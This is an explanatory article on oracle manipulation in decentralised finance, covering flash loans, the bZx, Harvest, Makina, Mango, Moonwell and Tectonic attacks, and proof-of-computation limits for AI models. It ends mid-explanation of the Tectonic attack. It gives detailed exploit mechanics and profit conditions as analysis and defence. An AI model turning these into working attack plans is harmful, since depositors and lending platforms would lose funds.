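# Oracle manipulation in decentralised finance as a model for attacks on verified AI systems

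## What does a proof of computation leave on trust?

Oracle manipulation is a way of taking money from a financial program by supplying it with a false price. The program runs exactly as its developers wrote it, and every computer that checks the run agrees on the result, but money is lost because the price was false. Attackers have done this repeatedly since 2020 in decentralised finance (DeFi), a collection of lending and trading services that run as programs on blockchains instead of through banks. Engineers can now attach proofs to the outputs of AI models, but these proofs have the same limit as the checks on a DeFi program. They show that the computation was done correctly, not that its input was true.

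A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers, called nodes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a bulletin board where people can add messages but nobody can remove them, and the nodes follow a protocol that makes them agree on the order. Some of those messages are programs called smart contracts, which every node runs identically and which can hold money and pay it out without an employee reviewing the payment first.

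### Lending without a loan officer

Lending is the clearest example of a contract that depends on a price. Sadeghi and Feinstein (2026), in *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees*, put the value in DeFi lending platforms at around $80 billion in October 2025. Depositors earn interest by placing tokens in a common pool, which others borrow from. Borrowers are anonymous and have no credit history, so the contract requires them to deposit collateral worth more than the loan.

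A user can borrow up to a set share of a deposit's reported value, called the collateral factor. If the factor is 0.8, someone who deposits 10 tokens at a reported price of $100 each can borrow up to $800, usually in a stablecoin, a token whose issuer aims to keep its price at one dollar.

Prices move, so the platform also needs a running test of whether the collateral still covers the debt. Sadeghi and Feinstein give the usual one, the health factor:

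health factor = (liquidation threshold × amount of collateral × price of collateral) ÷ value of the debt

The liquidation threshold is another discount, which the platform sets for each kind of collateral. With a threshold of 0.85, the borrower above starts with a health factor of 0.85 × 10 × 100 ÷ 800, or about 1.06. If the token drops to $90, the health factor drops to about 0.96. Anything below 1 allows an outsider (nearly always a bot) to liquidate the position by repaying some or all of the debt and taking collateral in return, plus a bonus. If the token falls to $70 before anyone does this, only $700 of collateral backs $800 of debt. The borrower then has no reason to repay, and the missing $100 is bad debt, which comes out of the depositors' pool.

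The contract's own records contain the threshold, the amount deposited and the amount owed, but not the price. If the contract receives a price of $300 for a token that trades at $100, the same 10 tokens support a loan of $2,400, and if the borrower doesn't repay, the collateral is worth $1,400 less than the debt. An error in the other direction hurts borrowers, because a reported price of $90 is enough to liquidate a position that was safe at the true price.

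### The oracle problem

A smart contract cannot look up a token's price on a website, because every node that runs the contract must get the same result. If a thousand nodes each asked for the price, the answers would arrive at slightly different moments and some would differ, so the nodes could no longer agree on what the contract had done. *Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Asynchronous Faulty Settings* (2025) explains that, for this reason, smart contracts can use only data that is already on the chain.

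A smart contract that depends on an asset's price has to get it from a price oracle, which is a service or another contract that supplies the price. The oracle may be a company, a committee of servers that fetch prices separately and combine them, or an exchange that itself runs on the blockchain. With such an exchange, all nodes see the same price, but a large enough trade can move it. Flash loans, which are unsecured loans taken and repaid within one transaction, let people with little money make very large trades.

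Each of these arrangements gives the nodes a number to agree on without ensuring that it is true. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (Caldarelli, 2025) defines the oracle problem as the contradiction that blockchains exist to remove the need for trusted intermediaries, yet must rely on them for facts about the outside world because blockchains cannot verify those facts. Caldarelli considers the problem more epistemological than technical, which seems right, since faster or better-protected delivery cannot correct a reading that was false at the source.

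*The oracle problem and the future of DeFi* (Duley, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2023), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, gives the example of two developers who set up a contract that moves cryptocurrency between them according to the temperature in a certain city on a certain date. One of them bribes the oracle to report less than 10°C on a warmer day, and the contract pays the briber. If they had written it to pay every day for a year based on that one reading, the payments would continue even after everybody had learnt of the bribe, because nobody can correct the reading once it is on the chain. This assumes that nobody can change the contract either. Some developers keep the power to pause or amend their contracts, but users then have to trust the developers.

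The word "oracle" has an older meaning in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. There, an oracle is a black box that answers any question of a given type in a single step, even a question that no program could settle, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running. A computation that can query such a box is called "oracle-aided computation", and theorists use it to study which other problems would become easy if one problem could be solved in a single step. An oracle in this sense is right by definition, whereas a blockchain oracle is a service with owners and software, and it can be wrong or corrupt. In both settings, the caller receives an answer without seeing how it was produced.

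### What the proof establishes

A blockchain gets its assurance by brute force, since every node repeats every step. That is too expensive for heavy computation. A proof of computation is evidence, cheap to check, that a stated program M, run on a stated input x, gave a stated output y. In symbols it is just

M(x) = y

or, in the wording of Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, "I executed this program on this input and obtained this output." The party that ran the program is the prover and the party that checks is the verifier, who may need only milliseconds for a run that took hours.

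Wen and colleagues describe how this works for general-purpose programs. The prover runs the program and records every intermediate value in a table with one row per instruction. A valid table must satisfy a fixed set of equations. On a row that holds an addition, for instance, the result must equal the sum of the two operands, with the wraparound that 32-bit hardware would give. The prover then produces one short proof that all the equations hold, which the verifier checks without rerunning the program or seeing the table. Secure hardware instead produces an attestation, a signed statement about the code it ran.

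The guarantee rests on soundness. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) uses the standard definition, which is that an adversary with any realistic amount of computing power has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of a false statement. That chance is not zero, and the bound assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

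Often the prover wants to keep the input private. A commitment makes that possible. It is a short value, c, which the prover computes from the data together with a random number r and then publishes. Nobody can read the data from c, and the prover cannot later pretend that c stood for different data. (Without r, anyone could find a hidden salary by trying every plausible salary until one matched.) The statement then becomes: the prover knows some x and r such that

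c = Commit(x, r) and M(x) = y

A company can commit to the weights of an AI model in the same way. This is the basis of zkML, which uses such proofs to show that a machine-learning model ran correctly. A commitment fixes the value of x, but that value can still be false.

### Where things go wrong

**The program can be wrong.** In August 2026 attackers exploited a flaw in how Cosmos EVM, software for running smart contracts, handled balances. The Hacker News' *Cosmos EVM Flaw Exploited After Cosmos Labs Knew Every Blockchain Running It* (2026) reports six affected chains. A proof that the code ran as written would not have prevented the attacks, because the flaw was in the code itself. A program's settings can also be wrong. Dotcom's *Common Vulnerabilities* describes a user of the lending platform Morpho who set up a pool with sound code but the wrong decimal conversion between a gold-backed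 token and a dollar token. An attacker drained $230,000 from the pool without falsifying a price.

**The proof can be forged.** Soundness is proved for a system's design, but its implementation can contain mistakes. Wen and colleagues tested six leading systems that prove runs of ordinary programs and found 14 previously unknown bugs, which the developers have since patched. Most of the bugs that their tool detects, old and new, are gaps in the equations that a run must satisfy. In an older bug, in a system called OpenVM, the equations left out a single limit. An instruction carried the constant 4,095, the 12-bit code for −1. OpenVM split the constant into a low part and a high part, then rebuilt it as low + 256 × high, which is 255 + 256 × 15. The high part of a 12-bit number cannot exceed 15, but the equations did not enforce this. A dishonest prover could enter 31 instead, changing the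 constant to 8,191, and get a valid proof of a run that never happened.

Forged proofs have also caused financial losses. Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* (2026) reports that the FoomCash protocol lost $2.26 million because its developers deployed a verifier with two parameters set to the same value, which made it accept any withdrawal proof. The same mistake emptied Veil Cash, which zkSecurity's *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* describes as the first known malicious exploit of its kind on a live system. The mathematics behind the proofs can also weaken. White's *Assume it's cooked* reports that Ethereum Foundation researchers have warned people to now treat BN254, an elliptic curve used in many such proofs, as insecure. The privacy service Tornado Cash, which held about $491 million at the time, relies on that curve, and nobody can change its contracts.

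**The input can be false.** In this case, the code does what its developers intended and the proof is sound, but the result is still harmful. This failure is called an input fault, and DeFi's record of manipulated prices illustrates it. Better code and better cryptography do not prevent it. Caldarelli describes an early oracle service, Oraclize, that attached cryptographic proofs to its data. The proofs could show that nobody had altered the data in delivery, but not that the data was truthful. Allen and colleagues make the same point about records on a blockchain, which provide "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth." The input x does not have to be a single number. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) considers a prover who estimates which training examples shaped a model's predictions, but uses skewed samples, perhaps innocently. A general-purpose proof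 could still confirm that the calculation ran correctly on those samples.

"Provably correct" therefore needs a narrow definition. An output y is provably correct when a valid proof in a sound system shows that a stated program M produces y from a stated input x. "Correct" here applies only to the computation of y from x, not to anything that happened before it.

### A loan on a false income

Allen and colleagues use loan applications as an example of the gap. Applicants typically download or photograph their own financial documents and upload them, so the lender cannot be certain that they are authentic. In an invented example, a lender's model approves any loan of up to four times annual income. An applicant who earns 30,000 asks for 300,000 and states an income of 90,000. Four times 90,000 is 360,000, so the model approves the loan. The lender has published a commitment to the model, the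 applicant has committed to the stated income, and the lender produces a valid proof of the run.

| Statement | Does the proof support it? |
|---|---|
| The committed model approves this loan for an income of 90,000 | Yes |
| The lender did not swap in another model | Yes, if the verifier checks against the published commitment |
| The income in the run is the one the applicant committed to | Yes |
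| The applicant earns 90,000 | No |
| A bank or employer vouched for the figure | No, unless the program also checks their signature |
| Four times income is a sensible limit | No |
| The applicant can repay | No |

The lender could just as well prove that the model refuses the loan for an income of 30,000. Both proofs would be valid and would not contradict each other, since both statements about the model are true. Deciding which proof applies to the applicant requires knowing what the applicant earns.

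If the lender required an employer's signature on the payslip and the program checked it, the proof would support the statement that the employer signed for 90,000. This would be an improvement, because typing a false number is much easier than getting an employer to sign one. But the lender would then depend on the employer, much as a DeFi contract depends on its oracle.

A similar problem has come up with real lending data. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) built proofs about a credit model using records of US mortgage applications from 2022, so that a bank could show its supervisor how far approval rates differed between groups of applicants without handing over the model or the records. They produced 32 proofs covering 32,768 applications, all of which verified. During the work, they found that the software had treated a sentinel code, a special number that stands in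 for an ordinary value in a data field, as a real quantity. This distorted the fairness statistic. They fixed it with a published set of cleaning rules, and concluded that supervisors need to see such rules before the other proofs mean anything. But they had noticed the bad value because it was extreme enough to make the proving fail. An income wrongly recorded as 90,000 instead of 30,000 would not have caused a failure, and the proof would still have verified.

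## How does a flash loan change the price a contract reads?

An attacker can create a false token price by trading alone, without the lie that a loan applicant or their employer would have to tell to put a false income on record. This can work if the contract reads its price from an exchange on the same blockchain, and a flash loan can pay for the trades.

### The constant-product market

A conventional exchange matches buyers with sellers. An automated market maker, a common kind of exchange on blockchains, instead holds a pool of two assets and trades with anybody at a price that follows from a formula. Liquidity providers put the assets in and earn fees. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, describe the simplest formula, the constant product. If the pool holds x tokens and y dollars, then every trade, ignoring fees, must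 leave their product unchanged:

x × y = k

The spot price, meaning the price at one instant, is the ratio of the two:

price = y ÷ x

In their example, a pool holds 10 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and 10 WBTC (a token that represents bitcoin), so the spot price of one WBTC is 1 ETH. A trader who pays in 10 ETH can take out 5 WBTC, because the product of the two balances stays at 100 (20 × 5). The trader has paid 2 ETH for each WBTC, double the starting price, a gap traders call slippage. But the spot price has quadrupled to 4 ETH (20 ÷ 5).

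If a purchase of any size multiplies the money in the pool by s, the buyer pays s times the old price on average. The spot price, which is the price of the next tiny purchase, rises to s² times the old price. After a large purchase, the spot price is well above the average price the buyer just paid.

Normally the distortion does not last. When WBTC costs 4 ETH in one pool and 1 ETH everywhere else, other traders profit by buying it elsewhere and selling it into the expensive pool until the prices match. This arbitrage makes manipulation with ordinary transactions risky, because the manipulator has overpaid for WBTC and other traders are already pushing the price back down.

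### Borrowing for one transaction

A blockchain transaction can contain many steps involving several contracts. It is atomic, meaning that either all the steps take effect or none do. If a condition fails at the last step, the nodes discard the effects of all the earlier steps.

In a flash loan, the lending contract hands over the money at the start of a transaction and checks at the end that it has come back. If it hasn't, the whole transaction is cancelled, including the loan. The lender therefore doesn't need collateral or any knowledge of the borrower, and can offer its entire pool to anyone who asks. Aave, a lending platform, began promoting flash loans in January 2020. By September, Qin and colleagues report, its pool exceeded $1 billion and it charged 0.09%, or $900 on a million dollars. Some lenders charge nothing. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Makina Core Smart Contracts*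 (2026), an audit of an asset manager, describes code that accepts flash loan fees from one version of Aave and requires every other provider's fee to be zero.

Cancellation also protects the borrower. Someone who borrowed a million dollars from a bank and bought tokens at twice their usual price would be stuck with them if the next part of the plan failed. If a flash borrower cannot repay, the token purchase is cancelled along with the loan, and the borrower loses only the transaction fee, typically a few dollars. Other traders cannot move the price partway through the transaction. Qin and colleagues compare an atomic transaction to locking every market involved until the last step is done. The starting state of those markets is public, and a trader who knows it can calculate the result of each step in advance.

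Some risk remains. A position that outlasts the transaction can lose value, and somebody else may copy the plan and get in first.

Most flash loans don't involve manipulation. Qin and colleagues found 5,616 flash loans from Aave between January and September 2020, mostly used for arbitrage and for liquidating loans. In July 2020, for example, a trader borrowed about $2 million in one stablecoin, swapped it for another in one pool, swapped it back in a second pool, and made $16,182 from the price difference. Qin and colleagues find it hard to draw a firm line between this kind of trade and an attack, but they suggest two signs of an attack: the trader profits from a distortion created within the same transaction, and other market participants bear the loss.

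### A worked example

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000,000, and a lending contract values collateral at the pool's spot price, with a collateral factor of 75%. Assume there are no fees. A trader with no money of their own takes a flash loan of $1,000,000.

| Step | Tokens in pool | Dollars in pool | Spot price | What the trader holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the flash loan | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
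| Buys 500 tokens | 500 | 2,000,000 | $4,000 | 500 tokens |
| Deposits the tokens and borrows against them | 500 | 2,000,000 | $4,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Repays the flash loan | 500 | 2,000,000 | $4,000 | $500,000 |

The lending contract multiplied 500 tokens by $4,000, got $2,000,000, and lent the trader 75% of that, or $1,500,000. The arithmetic was correct, but the trader will never repay $1,500,000 to recover tokens worth $500,000 at the old price, so the lender has lost $1,000,000.

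The trader has only half of that. The other half is still in the pool, where the price is now $4,000 for a token that costs $1,000 elsewhere. Other traders, who need not have been involved in the attack, can buy 500 tokens for $500,000 and sell them to the pool for $1,000,000, making $500,000. Their trades return the pool to its starting balances, so the liquidity providers end up with what they had before.

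This kind of attack is profitable when moving the price costs less than the extra money the attacker can borrow at the false price. Here the trader paid $1,000,000 for tokens worth $500,000, so moving the price cost $500,000. The trader then borrowed $1,500,000 against those tokens, which was $1,000,000 more than they were worth, and made a profit of $500,000.

In terms of s, the trader pays s times the true price for each token, and the lender advances the collateral factor times s² times the true price. The trader comes out ahead if

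collateral factor × s > 1

With a factor of 75%, s must exceed 1.33, so the trader has to push the spot price above about 1.78 times its true level. In the example, s is 2. If the pool were ten times as large, the same million dollars would raise the price only to $1,210. The trader would get about 909 tokens and could borrow about $825,000 against them, which is too little to repay the flash loan, so the transaction would be cancelled.

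A flash loan of $10,000,000 would make the attack work again in the larger pool, but only if the lending contract had $15,000,000 to pay out. The trader's own wealth doesn't come into it. The danger comes from a small market setting the price for a contract that holds a lot of money. (Somebody with a million dollars of their own could do the same without a flash loan, at greater risk.)

### Two attacks on bZx

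In February 2020, within weeks of Aave launching flash loans, attackers took money twice in four days from bZx, a platform for lending and for trading with borrowed money. Only the second attack was oracle manipulation, though people often cite both as the start of it.

On 15 February a trader took a flash loan of 10,000 ETH, put up 1,300 of it at bZx, and opened a bet against ETH with five times leverage. To fill the order, bZx sold 5,637.62 ETH for WBTC on the exchange Uniswap, in a pool that held only 2,817.77 ETH and 77.09 WBTC. The constant-product formula gives a very poor price for an order twice the size of the pool's ETH balance. bZx received 51.35 WBTC at about 110 ETH each, up from 36.55 before the order. The trader, who had borrowed 112 WBTC from another platform, Compound, then sold it to the same pool at the inflated price.

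That second loan was still open after the transaction ended, so the trader carried some risk. The trader spent two days buying back WBTC in small amounts to repay it. Qin and colleagues calculate that the trader ultimately gained 1,193.69 ETH, or roughly $350,000, and that bZx's lenders lost 2,330.86 ETH.

Uniswap followed its formula here, Compound had enough collateral for its loan, and the flash lender got its money back. The fault was in bZx's own code. It contained a check that should have cancelled any trade that left the customer's position worth less than nothing, but the code did not call that check properly. CoinDesk's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About the DeFi Flash Loan Attack* reports that bZx's post-mortem blamed both pricing data and a bug. Quantstamp's *10 Quick and Dirty Facts about the bZx Hacks* states more firmly that this was not an oracle attack, because bZx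 was using Uniswap to trade, not to look up a price. That seems the better reading. A working check would have stopped the trade, so this was mainly a case of faulty code.

The attack of 18 February exploited an input fault. bZx valued collateral using prices from on-chain exchanges, and did so for every asset, according to samczsun's *Taking undercollateralized loans for fun and for profit*. For sUSD, a stablecoin, the prices came from Uniswap and from a reserve on another exchange, Kyber. One ETH normally bought about 268 sUSD. The attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ETH and spent 900 of it buying sUSD on those two markets, until one ETH bought only 106 sUSD on Uniswap and 108 from the Kyber reserve. bZx then valued sUSD at about two and a half times its real value. The attacker bought more sUSD elsewhere at the normal rate, deposited all the sUSD with bZx, and borrowed 6,799.27 ETH.

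The figures that Qin and colleagues give fit the profit condition exactly:

| | ETH |
|---|---|
| Paid for the sUSD | 4,417.86 |
| Real value of that sUSD | 4,099.30 |
| Cost of moving the price | 318.56 |
| Borrowed against the sUSD | 6,799.27 |
| Released by the false price (loan minus real value) | 2,699.97 |
| Attacker's profit (released minus cost) | 2,381.41 |

The attacker's profit was worth about $634,900, and the transaction fee was $118.79. Moving the price was cheap because the markets were much smaller than the lender. The Uniswap pool held about 880 ETH, and bZx had up to 11,086 ETH to lend. The Block's *bZx outlines changes in development framework after DeFi lending protocol exploits* (2020) puts the loss at $645,000, which is close to the attacker's gain. The lenders' shortfall was larger, at 2,699.97 ETH, or about $764,000 at that day's price.

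This time bZx's code worked as its developers intended. It read the price from the two markets they had chosen, used the one less favourable to the borrower, and required collateral worth one and a half times the loan. Using two markets didn't help because the attacker had moved the price in both.

Qin and colleagues also wrote an optimiser that took about 13 milliseconds to find trade sizes that would have raised the attacker's profit to $1.1 million. So the actual loss is not a good guide to how much was at risk.

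### Harvest Finance and the 3% check

Contracts that don't make loans can also lose money this way. Harvest Finance ran vaults, which pooled users' deposits and invested them in other DeFi services. A depositor received shares, priced at the value of the vault's assets divided by the number of shares. Part of the money was in a pool on Curve, an exchange for stablecoins, so the share price depended on the state of that pool.

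Harvest Finance's *fUSDC/fUSDT Economic Attack Oct 26 2020* reports that attackers began draining the project's vaults for USDC and USDT, two large stablecoins, at 02:53 UTC on 26 October 2020. They traded on Curve to push the two coins' prices apart, which lowered the apparent value of the vaults' holdings. They then bought vault shares cheaply and cashed them in at the regular price. Users noticed their balances falling about 37 minutes later. The project first put the loss at $24 million. The Block's *DeFi protocol Harvest Finance exploited, attacker drained $33.8M and then returned $2.5M* later put the amount drained at $33.8 million.

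A hypothetical vault has $1,000,000 of assets and 1,000,000 shares, and a distorted reading makes the assets look 1% less valuable than they are. A new depositor who puts in $1,000,000 at $0.99 a share gets about 1,010,101 shares. Once the reading is correct again, the vault holds $2,000,000 and the new depositor's shares are worth about $1,005,025. The profit of about $5,025 comes from the earlier depositors.

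Harvest's contract had a safeguard that rejected deposits when the price discrepancy exceeded 3%. *Harvest Finance*, published by Rekt, an outlet with anonymous authors, reports that one round of the attack earned about $0.5 million on $60.6 million, or less than 1%, and that the attacker repeated the cycle 32 times. The safeguard never stopped the attacker, probably because each round stayed within the tolerance and the check did not limit the total across rounds. Each round still earned a large sum because the attacker could deposit tens of millions of dollars at a time.

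As far as the published accounts show, the code correctly divided assets by shares and correctly found that the discrepancy was below 3%. The developers had chosen a test that could not detect this attack. The team wrote, "We made an engineering mistake, we own up to it."

### Makina, January 2026

Six years after bZx, attackers could still profit from a spot reading. Makina manages investments on several blockchains and issues tokens that represent shares in them. It priced one of these tokens, DUSD, by dividing the total value of the assets behind it by the number of tokens. A Curve pool where people swapped DUSD for USDC used that share price as a reference for its own rate.

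CertiK's *Makina Incident Analysis* describes the attack of 20 January 2026. The attacker took flash loans of 280 million USDC, bought about 9.2 million DUSD with 10 million of it, and used much of the rest to distort other Curve pools. Makina's accounting used readings from those pools to value one of its investments, so the investment's recorded value rose from about $3.1 million to $19.4 million. Total assets rose on paper from $51.6 million to $67.9 million, and the share price from 1.01 to 1.33. The attacker then sold the 9.2 million DUSD for nearly 12.8 million USDC. The theft came to 1,299 ETH, or about $4.13 million.

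Makina also had cryptographic verification, and it worked. Its system ran only instructions that a risk manager had approved in advance, and each instruction had to come with a Merkle proof, a short proof that an item belongs to a list whose fingerprint is already on record. The instruction that read the Curve pools was on the list, so its proof was valid. The system executed it as written, added up the values and divided by the number of tokens. The proof did not cover whether the pools were in a normal state at that moment. QuillAudits' *Makina’s $4M Hack* (2026) attributes the loss to a lack of checks on those values before they entered the accounts. Anyone could also trigger an accounting update, even in the middle of their own transaction.

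Rekt's *Makina* counts six earlier security reviews by five firms and harshly criticises them. One was a public contest whose rules excluded losses from "oracle price/liquidity pool manipulation", and the investment in the Curve pools began only after that contest had ended. The criticism is partly unfair. ChainSecurity's report lists the approved instructions as outside its scope, and a note attached to the first version it reviewed, from May 2025, tells risk managers to consider manipulation when valuing any asset that is a claim on another asset. The auditors had examined the code that checks and runs instructions. Whoever approved each instruction was responsible for judging whether the number it read was trustworthy.

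The person who planned the attack got nothing, because an automated trading bot copied their attack contract once it was on the blockchain and ran the attack before they could, one block later. One recipient of the money returned 920 ETH after keeping a 10% bounty, and another returned 157 ETH. According to QuillAudits, Makina had recovered over $3.65 million within a week.

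## How has false data reached DeFi contracts since 2020?

The attackers of bZx, Harvest Finance and Makina used flash loans to distort a price for one transaction. Other attackers have moved prices over several minutes with their own money, or tricked the people who control a contract's settings. Some have apparently tampered with data sources outside the blockchain. Several groups have counted these attacks, and their figures seem at first to conflict.

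### What the counts measure

Tim Hall and Remo Stieger counted flash loan attacks for *Flash in the pan*, a paper in the Journal of Financial Crime. According to Chowdhary (2026), in *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits*, they searched 20.63 billion transactions on seven blockchains and found 72 such attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, which cost $1.211 billion. They also counted 254 successful DeFi attacks of all kinds over the same period, which cost $6.568 billion, so flash loans played a part in 28% of the attacks and 18% of the losses.

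Hall and Stieger divided the 72 attacks into those that manipulated a price feed and those that exploited a flaw in a contract's logic. Logic flaws accounted for 28% of flash loan losses up to January 2022 and 55% after that. Chowdhary takes this to mean that attackers are giving up on oracle manipulation.

The percentages are weak evidence for that, because a few attacks dominate the losses. Thefts of $10 million or more make up over 88% of the total. The largest, evidently the March 2023 attack on the lending platform Euler, took $197 million. An attack on a project's voting system, evidently that of the stablecoin project Beanstalk in April 2022, took $181 million. Both happened in the later period and exploited logic.

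Some arithmetic shows how much depends on them. Call the losses of the later period L, in millions of dollars. Logic flaws account for 0.55 × L. Without the two large attacks, which add up to 378, the share becomes

(0.55 × L − 378) ÷ (L − 378)

L cannot be more than 1,211, the total for the whole study, so this share is at most 35%. The share is below the earlier period's 28% unless L is above about 1,008, which would mean that five-sixths of all losses occurred in the later period. Two attacks may therefore explain the whole shift.

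The study also leaves out attacks that didn't use a flash loan. TRM Labs' *Number of Price-Manipulation Attacks Hits All-Time High* (2026) counts price manipulation with or without one. TRM, a company that traces stolen cryptocurrency, recorded 32 such attacks in the first eight months of 2026, more than in any earlier full year. They made up about one in eight hacks, compared with one in 17 in 2022, but their share of the stolen money stayed flat.

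Price manipulation attacks can become more common without taking a larger share of the stolen money, because a few very large thefts account for most of the losses. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) counts 207 hacks of all kinds in the first half of 2026, with losses of $972 million. About $577 million of that was stolen in two April thefts, from the trading platform Drift and from KelpDAO. The other 205 hacks averaged less than $2 million each, and the typical loss was $219,000. A few dozen more price manipulation attacks of that size would noticeably raise the method's share of incidents but barely change its share of losses.

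Hall and Stieger's figures don't contradict TRM's. Hall and Stieger give the share of losses within flash loan attacks up to mid-2024, while TRM counts price-manipulation attacks up to August 2026. Neither set of figures shows that oracle manipulation is dying out. TRM's suggest that it has become more common, though some of the increase could come from better detection of small thefts.

### Which attacks count as price manipulation?

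The security firm CertiK's count for 2025 conflicts more directly with TRM's. AMBCrypto's *Crypto price manipulation hits $42M in 2025 as Popcat exposes DeFi vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that CertiK tracked 51 price-manipulation incidents that year, with losses of $42 million. TRM must have counted 31 or fewer, because its 32 for 2026 is a record.

The two firms must be using different definitions. For example, TRM ranks the May 2025 theft from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, among the three largest price-manipulation exploits on record, above one that it puts at $75 million. CertiK's total for all of 2025 is $42 million, so CertiK must have put Cetus in another category.

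The Cetus attacker used a flash loan to move a pool's price, but most of the damage came from a faulty overflow check, which should have caught numbers too large for the program to handle. The fault let the attacker put in almost nothing and get credit for an enormous deposit. An accurate price would not have prevented this, so Cetus is better classed as a code failure. Moving it out of TRM's category would remove one of the largest losses there.

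TRM made the opposite choice with Drift, leaving it off its list of price manipulation thefts. The attacker used a worthless token as collateral, which Drift's oracles priced at about a dollar, and stole about $285 million. That would put the theft near the top of any such list, but TRM's analysts think other failures mattered more, above all the deception of people who controlled the platform. Their judgement is reasonable, but the flat share of stolen value attributed to price manipulation therefore depends partly on how analysts classify two or three very large thefts.

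### Mango Markets and the meaning of a false statement

In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. He used two accounts to trade with himself, leaving one with a large bet that MNGO, the platform's own token, would rise. He then bought MNGO on other exchanges. Few people traded it, so his purchases raised the price more than tenfold in under an hour. Mango's oracles passed on the new price, its contracts credited the bet with a large profit, and Eisenberg borrowed other users' deposits against that profit.

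Eisenberg took more risk than a flash borrower would have, because his purchases were ordinary trades that he could not cancel if the plan failed. But a price that stays high for many minutes also affects oracles that would never register a distortion lasting one transaction.

TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* reports that he later returned $67 million in a settlement with the Mango DAO, the group of token holders who governed the platform. He admitted what he had done and said it was legal.

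A jury disagreed in April 2024 and convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three verdicts. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) gives the two grounds. Prosecutors had not linked the trading closely enough to New York, where they brought the case, and had not proved the false statement that wire fraud requires. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that the judge acquitted Eisenberg on one charge and vacated the other two convictions, leaving the Justice Department to decide whether to retry him on those.

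The ruling did not establish that "code is law", meaning that whatever a contract permits is lawful, although people sometimes describe it that way. Venue determines where a trial may take place, not whether the conduct was a crime. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the way Mango's software worked did not excuse what happened elsewhere. The court judged the alleged manipulation of MNGO on other exchanges by its effect on the broader market.

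On the wire fraud charge, it is hard to identify a false statement. A loan applicant who invents an income lies to the lender, but Mango's contracts took the price of MNGO from exchanges where people really had traded at that price, not from Eisenberg. The price was still a very bad guide to what Mango could recover if he kept the money.

Traders can also move a price with orders they plan to cancel. AMBCrypto describes an alleged case on the exchange Hyperliquid in November 2025. A trader used 19 wallets to place large orders to buy Popcat, a joke cryptocurrency, and then cancelled them. The price fell 43%, and the exchange liquidated $63 million of positions.

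### Moonwell and Tectonic, August 2026

The Mango method has become cheaper as lending platforms have accepted more obscure tokens. Two platforms lost money this way within three days in August 2026. *~$23M Lost* (2026), a weekly review by the security firm BlockSec, finds that both attackers inflated two numbers at once.

The extra number comes from the way these platforms record deposits. A depositor receives shares in a market, and the contract works out how many tokens each share represents:

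exchange rate = (cash + outstanding loans − reserves) ÷ number of shares

When a user borrows against those shares, the contract calculates

collateral value = shares × exchange rate × price

The price comes from an oracle, and the exchange rate comes from the contract's own books. Outsiders can change the exchange rate because anyone can send tokens to the contract without asking for shares. This raises the contract's token balance but not the number of shares, so every existing share appears to be worth more.

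Moonwell, a lender on the Base blockchain, let users borrow up to 50% of the value of their collateral in MAMO, a little-traded token. On 27 August an attacker sent Moonwell more than 53 million MAMO without formally depositing it, which multiplied the amount of MAMO each deposit share represented by 3.68. Moonwell's cap on MAMO didn't block the transfer because it applied only to formal deposits. The attacker also bought MAMO on exchanges until the oracle's price had risen from about $0.0106 to $0.43. Together, these changes meant that a share that had supported a loan of $1 now supported one of about $149. The attacker borrowed $11.03 million, and about $9.13 million of debt remained after liquidations.

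Three days later, somebody did much the same to Tectonic, the largest lender on the Cronos blockchain. The token this time was Tectonic's own, TONIC, which had a small market. According to TRM, people had traded $305,931 of it in the previous week and only $18,316 on the day before the attack. Tectonic had accepted TONIC as collateral since February 2022, with a collateral factor of 20%. This exposed the platform to a very large risk for a feature that hardly anybody used. Users posted only $25,997 of TONIC as collateral in all of August.

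In the simplified constant-product market, an attack using collateral with a 20% collateral factor is profitable only if the spot price rises more than 25-fold, compared with about 1.78-fold for a factor of 75%. A 25-fold rise would be extremely expensive to cause in a widely traded asset, but it was not for TONIC.

Bitquery's *The $120 million Tectonic hack that shut down Cronos* (2026) reconstructs the attack from a copy of the chain's records. The attacker prepared for twelve days and rehearsed by moving about $1,900 of each of several assets through a contract. At 12:38:56 UTC on 30 August, with $5 million in real dollars on deposit, the attacker borrowed all the TONIC that Tectonic held, put it back, and borrowed it again. The attacker did this 98 times in a single transaction.

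According to BlockSec, putting the TONIC back was useful because much of it went back as a plain transfer and not as a repayment. In a hypothetical market with 100 shares, depositors have put in 100 tokens and somebody has borrowed them all. The contract counts no cash and 100 tokens of loans, so each share is worth one token. The borrower then transfers the 100 tokens back without repaying the loan. The contract now counts 100 tokens of cash as well as 100 tokens of loans, so each share is worth two tokens, although only 100 tokens exist.

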